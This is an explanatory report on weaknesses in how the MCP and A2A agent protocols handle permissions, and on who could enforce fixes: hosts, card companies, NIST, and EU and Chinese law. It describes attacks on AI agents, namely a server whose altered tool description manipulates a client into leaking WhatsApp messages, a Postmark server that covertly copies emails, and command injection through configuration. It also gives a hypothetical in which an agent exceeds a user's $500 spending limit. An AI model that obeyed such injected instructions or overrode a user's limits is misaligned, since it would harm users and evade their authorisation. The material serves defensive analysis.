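Under the new method, a client's ID is a web address. The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) page gives the example `https://app.example.com/oauth/client-metadata.json`. The app's maker publishes a file there containing the ID, the app's name and its permitted return addresses. The authorisation server fetches the file and checks that the ID matches the file's address and that the client's return address is on the list. An attacker can't add a return address to a well-known app's file without controlling its maker's website.

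The attacker can still publish a file on another website and give the app a convincing name. The user then has to notice the unfamiliar web address, unless the authorisation server accepts only trusted websites, which the Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves optional. Many apps also run on the user's computer and use a return address there, which another program on that computer could claim. MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* page acknowledges that the new method can't prevent this by itself. It requires the login page to show the host name in the return address, but 72 of the servers in Zhou's sample didn't show the address at all.

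The old method also remains available for clients and servers that don't support the new one. Clients should use it only as a fallback, but attackers can ignore this advice, so a server that adds the new method without closing or restricting the old one is still open to the attack in the first row of the table. If the server's operator closes the old method, clients that support only that method can't register themselves. Operators therefore have reason to wait for clients to change, and the makers of those clients have little reason to hurry while the old method works.

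The maintainers formally deprecated automatic registration in July 2026. They can remove it under MCP's rules in the first version released on or after 28 July 2027, more than two years after they adopted it. Existing servers could keep using it even after its removal. The web's move to encryption took much longer. Bucknall and colleagues note that encrypted connections became a standard in 2000, but half of the most popular websites were still unencrypted by default in 2017.

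### Approving a server that later changes

In May 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect government computer systems as well as gathering intelligence, published guidance titled *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. The NSA found that many products had no authentication. Others identified the caller but didn't distinguish between permission to read a record and permission to delete it. The NSA doesn't give figures, but Zhou's count supports the finding about missing authentication.

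The NSA describes users giving GitHub's MCP server blanket access to their accounts. The server's tools could read private code and write to public projects, so a compromised tool could publish a user's private code. OAuth can support narrower scopes, which would have reduced this risk, but someone has to define and request them.

The NSA was also concerned about approval. According to MCP's documentation, users should consent to what is done with their data, but "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Even when a product asks for consent, a server that the user has already approved can often change what it does without another prompt. Researchers demonstrated this with a malicious server that had a harmless description when the user installed it, then switched to one that manipulated the client into revealing messages from a separate, trusted WhatsApp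 server.

Something similar happened outside the laboratory with an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it gained users' trust over 15 versions before a later version secretly sent copies of their emails to an outside server. OAuth wouldn't have prevented this, because users wanted the package to have permission to send email. Asking them to approve each email probably wouldn't have helped either, because the server could have added the hidden recipient after they approved the expected recipient and text.

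Someone would have needed to inspect each new version of the package. MCP's official registry, a public catalogue of servers, relies on its community for moderation, and its developers put off source-code scanning until a later version of the registry.

Good records would at least help a company find out which emails had leaked. The NSA found that many MCP products kept no logs or recorded very little, and it recommended logging every tool call with its exact input and the identities involved. MCP's maintainers are retiring the protocol's own logging feature and direct developers to OpenTelemetry, a widely used system for monitoring software. The MCP changelog also lists a standard way to label requests, which should help a company trace one job across several services, but companies still choose whether to keep records.

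The July release addressed some of the NSA's other criticisms. The agency had worried about servers sending requests to clients, which reverses the usual direction and makes new attacks possible. The release replaced those requests with "input_required" replies.

The NSA also complained that MCP didn't specify how to renew or revoke tokens. The July text recommends short-lived access tokens and has rules for replacing refresh tokens, but it doesn't cover how the authorisation server works. If the shop's access tokens last an hour and the MCP server doesn't check with the authorisation server each time, the agent might go on issuing refunds for up to an hour after the owner withdraws permission.

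### Who should check the command?

A server on the user's own computer raises a different problem, because the host starts it by running a command stored in the host's configuration. In April 2026, the security company OX Security reported that MCP's official developer kits passed this command to the operating system without checking it. An attacker who could influence the configuration could therefore run any program on the computer. Products built with the kits inherited this behaviour.

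One proposed fix was for clients to launch only verified servers, each described in a published file called a manifest. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Anthropic replied that the behaviour wasn't a vulnerability in MCP. The protocol assumes that the configuration is trustworthy, so each host's developers are responsible for protecting it. A later update to MCP's security policy made this position clearer.

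Anthropic had a point, since the command is meant to start a program, and someone who can change a user's files can often do harm in other ways. The fix would also have stopped every existing local server from starting in the usual way until its author published a manifest.

But users don't always write the configuration themselves. Some hosts can install a local server with one click, using a command that may come from a stranger. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* page requires these hosts to show the whole command, warn that it will run code on the computer and get the user's approval. It recommends, but does not require, running the server in a sandbox. A user who can't read the command is in much the same position as a piano student facing Chrome's MIDI prompt, so the sandbox is probably the more useful protection.

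Anthropic's answer resembles the Japanese MIDI committee's rule that manufacturers were responsible for their own implementations. But unlike a musician with a faulty synthesizer, someone installing an MCP server is unlikely to notice whether the developers have met that responsibility. A check in the official kits would have protected users of many hosts at once.

### A spending limit that stops at the first agent

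Permissions become harder to enforce when one agent hands work to another. Suppose a user tells an assistant to book a flight for no more than $500. The assistant uses A2A to delegate the booking to a travel company's agent, which uses MCP to charge the user's card through a payment company's server. The travel company's agent chooses an $800 ticket.

| Connection | Who checks | What they check |
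|---|---|---|
| User to assistant | The assistant's host | Whether the assistant is staying within the user's instructions |
| Assistant to travel agent, through A2A | The travel company | Whether the assistant may request a booking |
| Travel agent to payment server, through MCP | The payment company | Whether the travel agent may charge cards |

The payment server receives a genuine token with the right audience and scope. The token belongs to the travel agent, which is allowed to charge cards, but the token doesn't contain the user's $500 limit. So the payment goes through even though every party followed the rules for checking tokens.

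The travel agent can't solve this by forwarding the assistant's token, because MCP's authorisation rules forbid a client from sending a server any token except one from that server's own authorisation server. The rule is sensible because a token that worked everywhere would let any company in the chain use it at all the others, and their logs might attribute a request to the wrong company. But the rule also means each connection has a separate permission, and the second doesn't automatically inherit the limits of the first.

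A limit on the assistant therefore applies to the payment only if someone passes it on. The assistant could include the $500 limit in its message, and the travel agent could respect it. The travel agent could also enter A2A's "authorisation required" state before paying. But A2A lets the travel company decide how to limit its own agent's tool calls.

According to Zhou and colleagues, the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, has identified this kind of repeated delegation as an unsolved problem. Part of the problem is how to narrow a permission each time one agent passes it to another. Zhou and colleagues also cite a proposal to extend OAuth with credentials for agents, which would limit what each agent could do and make it possible to audit the chain of delegation.

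For now, the user would be safer with a payment card that has its own $500 limit. The card company would refuse the $800 charge regardless of how many agents had handled the request or what they had told each other. But this works only for limits the card company can check. The company couldn't enforce an instruction to avoid overnight flights, for example.

In Zhou's sample, 81 of the 119 servers used OAuth to connect to another service on the user's behalf, and 18 of those had a flaw in how they did so. Twelve required the client's secret on the first connection but lacked the same protection on the second. Seven would accept an altered return address and could send the authorization code to the wrong place.

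A server that connects many clients to one outside service can also let one client use an approval the user gave for another. The outside service may recognise only the server and, because the user has already approved it, skip the approval page when a different client connects. Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority for the wrong party. The Model Context Protocol guidance requires such a server to get the user's consent separately for each client. This would stop an unknown client from using an earlier approval, but it wouldn't stop the approved travel agent from buying the $800 ticket.

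### When to ask a person, and what to record

The protocols could help by specifying when an agent must ask a person and what record it must leave. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) examines five protocols for both requirements: MCP; A2A; IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP); the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which routes messages between agents; and ERC-8004, a draft system for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain.

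| Protocol | Human escalation | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Absent | Partial |
| A2A | Absent | Absent |
| ACP | Absent | Absent |
| ANP | Absent | Absent |
| ERC-8004 | Absent | Partial |

Their criteria concern groups of agents that make decisions together, so a protocol can be rated "absent" even if it lets an agent consult a person. In their example, five agents judge whether a computer system meets a company's rules, and pass the decision to a vice-president if their average confidence falls below 0.6. An agent that asks its user before issuing a refund wouldn't meet this definition of human escalation. MCP therefore gets no credit for letting a server ask the user for information, and A2A gets none for letting tasks wait for authorisation.

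The finding is still useful for a single agent. Both protocols let an agent ask a person a question, but neither specifies when it must. The shop's agent could ask about every refund, only those above $100, or none, depending on how its developers and the shop's owner set it up.

For audit, Kang and Diponegoro wanted a record that would reveal tampering and let someone reconstruct how a decision was made. A2A has an optional extension that labels messages so a company can follow a job from one system to another, but it doesn't protect the records from later changes. They rated MCP "partial" because it had sessions and structured replies to tool calls. The maintainers removed sessions the month after the comparison, so MCP might now score lower.

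Companies can add better records themselves, and developers could standardise them through A2A's extension system, but Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had proposed such an extension by June 2026. Without one, a user who wanted to know why an assistant with a $500 limit had bought an $800 ticket might need logs from the assistant's host, the travel company and the payment company. Each could have kept different details, and the travel company might be the only one with a record of why its agent chose that fare.

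## Who could make firms respect permissions?

A $500 limit on a card works because the card company can refuse to pay the travel agent more than that. Firms have often followed technical rules that no law required when somebody they depended on could refuse to deal with them. Websites, the companies that vouch for websites, and shops that take cards have accepted rules this way, though the process took about twenty years on the web.

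### Encrypting the web

Anyone who runs a network between a website and its visitor can read or alter a page sent over plain HTTP. HTTPS prevents this by encrypting the connection. The browser company Netscape developed the encryption in the 1990s, and the IETF published HTTPS as a standard in 2000. Yet in 2017, half of the most popular sites still used plain HTTP by default, and most smaller sites didn't support HTTPS at all, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

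Payment pages were the main exception, because the card industry's rules required encryption. Other site owners had little reason to encrypt their pages. They needed a certificate, which is a signed file that lets a browser confirm it has reached the real site. Certificates cost money and were hard to install, even for specialists. Visitors got most of the benefit, and few of them would have noticed whether the owner had bought a certificate.

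In June 2015 the White House told federal agencies to move their public websites to HTTPS by the end of 2016. In December 2015 a non-profit project, Let's Encrypt, began giving anyone free HTTPS certificates, with software that could install and renew them automatically. Google's Chrome browser then penalized sites that stayed on plain HTTP by labelling their pages "Not secure". The label applied from January 2017 to pages that asked for a password or card number, and from July 2018 to every plain HTTP page.

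Bucknall and colleagues credit all of these measures, and it would be hard to separate their effects. The federal order covered only the government's own sites, so it can't explain much of the change by itself. The warnings gave other sites a reason to adopt HTTPS, and free certificates made it cheap. If Chrome had introduced its warning in 2010, a village football club would have had to buy a certificate or lose visitors.

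Some other security improvements have not yet had a similar push. DNSSEC, introduced in 2005, lets a computer check that the internet's address directory has given it a genuine answer. Bucknall and colleagues report that its adoption is still below 10 per cent, partly because each operator gains little until others adopt it too.

### Losing the browsers' trust

A certificate is only as reliable as the company that issues it. Every browser relies on a list of trusted issuers, and any issuer on the list can certify any website. One careless issuer can therefore endanger sites that have never done business with it.

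The CA/Browser Forum, which issuers and browser makers formed in 2005, writes common rules for issuing certificates ("CA" stands for certificate authority, another name for an issuer). Like the AAIF, it is a consortium without legal authority. A new rule needs the votes of two-thirds of the issuers taking part and a majority of the browser makers. Issuers obey because each browser maker can stop trusting their certificates.

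Entrust, a long-established issuer, lost that trust in 2024. It had issued more than 26,000 certificates without a web link that the rules required. Entrust had five days to revoke them under the rules, but at first decided not to because its customers would have had to replace them in a hurry. On 27 June Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, citing several years of broken rules and unkept promises to improve. The cut-off was 11 November 2024 for Chrome and 30 November for Mozilla's Firefox. Older certificates kept working until they expired, so customers had time to find another issuer. Early in 2025 Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo.

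The missing link had probably harmed nobody, but Google complained that an issuer that wouldn't follow a simple rule when it was inconvenient couldn't be relied on in an emergency.

The browser makers can also act without the Forum. In 2019 the Forum voted on a proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to 398, which would have limited how long a bad certificate could do damage. The browser makers voted for it, but most issuers voted against it and it failed. In February 2020 Apple announced that its Safari browser would reject longer certificates issued from that September. The issuers gave in because website owners want certificates that work on iPhones. When the Forum voted in April 2025 to cut the limit in stages to 47 days by 2029, no issuer voted against it.

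### Losing the right to take cards

Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies set up a council in 2006 to maintain a common security standard, PCI DSS, for businesses that handle card numbers. The council writes the standard, but the card companies enforce it through contracts. Visa's contract with a shop's bank makes the bank responsible for the shop's compliance, and the bank's contract with the shop passes on the duty and any penalty. The requirement therefore reaches businesses that have never dealt with Visa directly, whereas the user's $500 limit reached only the first agent.

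Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for American shops, had passed its security assessment before it disclosed a huge theft of card data in January 2009. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies in March and restored it that spring after a new assessment. Heartland also agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued Visa cards. Passing the assessment hadn't prevented the theft, but the penalties gave other processors a strong reason to improve their security beyond what they needed to pass.

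The same system can be harsh on a small business. After the card companies suspected that card numbers had been stolen from Cisero's, a family restaurant in Utah, its bank took about $10,000 from the owners' account and sued them for roughly $80,000 more. The owners countersued in 2011, saying investigators had found no proof of a theft. The owners had no part in writing the rules, and they couldn't realistically run a restaurant in a ski resort without taking cards.

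| | Encrypted web pages | Certificate issuers | Card payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the rule** | Browser makers, and the US government for its own sites | The CA/Browser Forum and each browser maker | The card companies' council |
| **Who checks** | The browser, on every visit | Independent auditors every year, and anyone who searches the public logs of certificates | Outside assessors for the largest businesses; most small ones assess themselves |
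| **What a violator loses** | Visitors who heed the warning | The browsers' trust, and so its customers | Money, and eventually the right to take cards |
| **Cost to a small firm** | Little, now that certificates are free | High for a small issuer, which needs audits and secure equipment; low for a website, which may have to switch issuer | A yearly questionnaire, often regular security scans, and penalties after a theft |

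### Who could refuse a tool or a host

Large hosts could refuse to connect to MCP servers that ignore permissions, much as browsers reject certificates from issuers that break their rules. By August 2026, ChatGPT's users were making 98 times as many MCP tool calls as in January, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Launches MCPA Certification to Validate MCP Expertise*. A company that sells access to a server would lose many customers if ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot all refused to connect to it.

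Hosts already use some of this power. MCP treats labels that describe a tool as read-only or destructive as hints, but Anthropic requires them for servers in its public directory, and OpenAI rejects apps whose labels are missing or wrong. Reviewers still have to check whether the labels are true, and users can usually connect to an unlisted server by entering its address.

Even a small risk of removal could change a maker's decision. In the clinic example, the server's maker saved $5,000 a year by leaving out a $20,000 safeguard for which customers would pay only $15,000 more. Suppose the maker earns $100,000 a year from customers who reach it through one host. Adding the safeguard would then be cheaper if leaving it out created more than a 5 per cent chance each year of losing that income.

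Bucknall and colleagues suggest a milder measure, which is for MCP's developer kits to warn users by default when an agent connects to an unverified server. This copies Chrome's "Not secure" label, but warnings work less well on people who approve almost every prompt they see. Somebody would also have to verify the servers.

Hosts can't be the only enforcers, because some of the worst failures are their own. A host that skips confirmations or keeps no logs won't enforce the rules against itself. The companies that hold the data and money could refuse requests from such a host. For example, the firm that stores the shop's orders could accept refund requests only from hosts that have promised by contract to show each refund to the owner first.

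Card companies are best placed to make firms respect permissions, because they already have contracts with everyone involved in a payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, includes a signed record of what the user authorised, which can contain a price limit. If card companies required this record for every purchase by an agent, the payment company could compare the $800 charge with the $500 limit. Merchants would have to change their systems, but they have done so before to comply with PCI DSS.

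A registry could inspect servers before listing them, though MCP's own registry has put off scanning code. It would have to inspect updates too, because the Postmark server became malicious only after 15 versions. If 10,000 servers each released one update a month and a person spent two hours reviewing each update, the reviews would take 240,000 hours a year, which is the work of about 130 full-time reviewers. Automated scanning would be far cheaper but would catch fewer problems.

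The only official certification for MCP tests people rather than products. The AAIF launched it on 14 September 2026 as the Model Context Protocol Associate exam, a supervised 120-minute online test with multiple-choice questions. Security and governance make up 24 per cent of the exam. An engineer who passes should be less likely to build a server that accepts tokens meant for another server. But the employer can still release a server with that flaw, and customers can't tell from the engineer's certificate whether the server is safe.

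A testing company could check quite a lot about a product from outside. For example, it could repeat Zhou and colleagues' checks for registration flaws every few months, much as card companies require regular scans. But it couldn't certify that two tools that are each safe alone would be safe together, or that the shop's owner wanted a particular $400 refund.

Insurers could make such tests a condition of cover. When ransomware claims rose around 2020, many of them stopped insuring companies that let staff log in with only a password. Agents are harder to insure because there is little data on past losses. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. A clinic whose policy has such a clause might have to pay for an agent's mistake itself. That would make the clinic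 more careful, but its patients could go without compensation if it ran out of money.

### Government purchasing and NIST

Governments can also set conditions as customers, which Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, call the "power of the purse". Bucknall and colleagues suggest that government agencies or large companies could require verified MCP servers for critical work. The US government already approves cloud services for federal use through a programme called FedRAMP. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, FedRAMP's director told vendors who were slow to fix security flaws to stay out of government, according to a headline that Nextgov/FCW ran beside Kelley (2026), *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

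A buyer needs a written requirement to put in the contract, and the US government doesn't have one yet for agents' permissions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes much of the federal government's security guidance, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes voluntary guidelines, support for open protocols, and research into agents' identities. The centre cannot make companies follow any of it. By October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026).

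The part most relevant to permissions began with a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposed that NIST's cybersecurity centre build a demonstration with commercial products and publish a practical guide. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has since published two blog posts, one in August and another, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), in October. But the listing for a 10 November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), still described the demonstration as "planned".

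The project also leaves out external agents from untrusted sources and concentrates on agents inside companies, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. It therefore doesn't cover delegations like the flight booking.

NIST's August post, *Back to the Future*, explains that outside agents are difficult because a company may be unable to tell a customer from the customer's agent, especially if the customer has given the agent a password. The post argues that people will keep sharing passwords unless the "secure path" is also the easy one, as Let's Encrypt made it for certificates.

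NIST also lists techniques that could narrow a permission. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, lets a client ask for something more specific than a fixed scope, such as one payment of a stated amount. Another proposal, Transaction Tokens, would carry the details of a permission along a chain of people and agents so that each step could narrow it. These would help with the $800 ticket, but only if the companies in the chain supported them. Bucknall and colleagues say that the warnings and mandates they suggest can spread a secure method only after somebody has defined it and put it in the specification. That work has not been done for many of the features MCP needs.

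### What the law requires

As of early December 2026, neither the EU nor the US federal government appears to have a law specifically about agents' calls to tools. General laws cover some of those calls, and China has begun to regulate agents on phones.

The EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk. Providers of high-risk systems have to document and monitor them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that they also have to assess the risks of misuse they could reasonably foresee. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties. Whether they apply depends mainly on what a system is for. An agent that screens job applicants can count as high-risk, while one that issues refunds for a small shop probably doesn't, even if both call tools through MCP.

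An older EU law comes closer to what the user with the $500 limit needs. Since 2019, payment rules have generally required banks to tie a customer's approval of an online payment to a particular amount and payee. If either changes, the approval is no longer valid. An agent with approval to pay an airline €500 couldn't use it to pay €800. Exceptions include some small payments and charges that a merchant makes under a standing agreement, so a customer who lets a travel company keep a card on file may not get this protection. Legislators didn't write the rule with agents in mind, but it applies whether a person or an agent fills in the payment form.

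The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require products sold from 11 December 2027 to have secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access. Its duty to report serious incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting has applied since September 2026. The Act more clearly covers installed software than services used only online, so a local MCP server is more likely to fall under it than a remote one.

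The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, and an injured person doesn't have to prove the maker was negligent. Somebody who lost forty private drafts to a commercially supplied `tidy_folder` might have a claim, because the directive covers destroyed data that isn't for professional use. The passenger who overspent by $300 wouldn't, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

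Liability can change what a maker does even if it covers only part of the harm. In the clinic example, $85,000 of the yearly harm fell on patients. The safeguard would pay for itself if the maker expected to compensate them for just over $5,000 of that, or about 6 per cent. But patients first have to find out about the leak and trace it to the server.

Ordinary US laws on fraud, privacy and computer access don't exempt AI agents. Faveri and colleagues found no federal law or regulation that applied to language models or agents in October 2025, but that is too strong if taken literally. In November 2025, Amazon used computer-access law to sue the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon for users, with their permission but not Amazon's.

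American law may even penalise people for sharing access. Under federal rules on electronic transfers, if a customer gives someone else the means to use a bank account, the bank generally doesn't have to treat that person's payments as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised. It isn't clear how a court would apply this to an AI agent.

Courts can also decide, after harm has occurred, who should have prevented it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, filed on 16 November 2026, may clarify what safeguards a developer owes the public. However, the case concerns model testing rather than an ordinary customer's tools.

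Blycha and colleagues argue that courts will struggle when agents from several organisations work together. MCP and A2A can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the right to give the permission. They are promoting their own design, a registry that links every agent to a legally responsible person. The Air Canada case shows that courts can manage when one company runs one chatbot. The $800 ticket supports their argument better, because the assistant's maker, the travel company and the payment company could each blame another.

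China has gone further in specifying when an agent should ask the user. In May 2026 three government bodies issued guidelines for agents. An official explained, in a translation by Sinocism, that agents' high permissions bring risks such as unauthorised actions and leaks of private data. Forkast reports that developers must sort decisions into those only the user can make, those the agent can make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent can make alone. The shop's agent might look up an order alone but need authorisation for a refund. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* says that high-risk sectors such as healthcare will face mandatory standards, registration with the government and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves.

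Much of this depends on rules that regulators have yet to write. China published seven national standards for connecting agents in June, including one for calling tools. *破解“信息孤岛”难题 智能体互联系列7项国家标准发布* (Fu, 2026) reports that officials plan to make the standards on agents' identity codes compulsory later. A general AI law was also still in preparation, and China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* says the government's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster progress on one. Legal Daily's *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026) reports that a newer five-year plan calls for better assessment and registration of agents.

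The most concrete duty is in a notice that China's industry ministry published on 6 November 2026. To get a network licence, phones, tablets and wearable devices with preinstalled agents must pass tests that include checks on those agents. The manufacturer must keep the device consistent with the version that passed, report major changes and have the changed device retested, according to National Business Daily's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026). These rules address the problem of products changing after approval, which MCP leaves to hosts and registries.

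The notice also calls for tighter management of how agents use permissions and encourages app developers to declare whether agents may call their apps, according to Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (Zhou, 2026). A manufacturer that can't get a licence can't sell the phone for use on China's networks, so this sanction is as serious as losing a browser's trust. But it covers only agents that come with a device. Other rules would have to cover a Chinese company running an agent on its own servers, or a foreign MCP server that the agent calls.

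### Gatekeepers and premature rules

A firm that can refuse dangerous products can also refuse a competitor's. Google runs its own certificate issuer, so it had a commercial interest in Entrust's removal. Google could still easily defend the decision, because the rules Entrust had broken were public, anyone could read the incident reports, and Mozilla reached the same conclusion.

Agents offer more opportunities for abuse. Google and Microsoft make hosts and also sell email, storage and office software that agents use. If one of them rejected a small company's email server as unsafe, outsiders might struggle to tell whether it was being cautious or protecting its own product. Amazon's case against Perplexity raises the same doubt, because Amazon has its own shopping assistant. Companies that make hosts could reduce the suspicion by publishing their criteria, applying them to their own tools,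 explaining refusals and allowing time to fix problems. They have little reason to do all this unless customers or competition authorities insist.

Fixed costs can exclude small firms even when nobody intends it. A $10,000 yearly assessment would take a fifth of the $50,000 a two-person firm earns from its server, but would be negligible for Microsoft. Free automated testing would help, as free certificates from Let's Encrypt did. Whoever demanded the tests would probably have to pay for them, as large technology companies and other donors pay for Let's Encrypt.

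A law could also require the wrong thing. If one had passed in the summer of 2025, it could have forced every MCP server to use automatic client registration, which the maintainers began replacing that November. The US government made this kind of mistake with OSI, the rival to the internet's protocols. From 1990 it required federal agencies to ask for OSI when they bought new networks. Many agencies bought it but kept using the internet protocols, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995.

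Waiting also has a drawback, because every new server built on a weak method will need fixing later. Bucknall and colleagues think this could already be happening with MCP, though they haven't measured it. The EU's payment rule suggests a way to act early without choosing a protocol. It requires that the customer has approved the specific amount for the specific payee, and lets banks decide how to ensure this. A similar rule for agents could require a company to show that the account's owner had authorised a refund of the amount requested, whether the request arrived through MCP, A2A or a protocol that replaces both. A rule for reading a patient's records would be much harder to write, because the harm depends on what the agent does with them afterwards.
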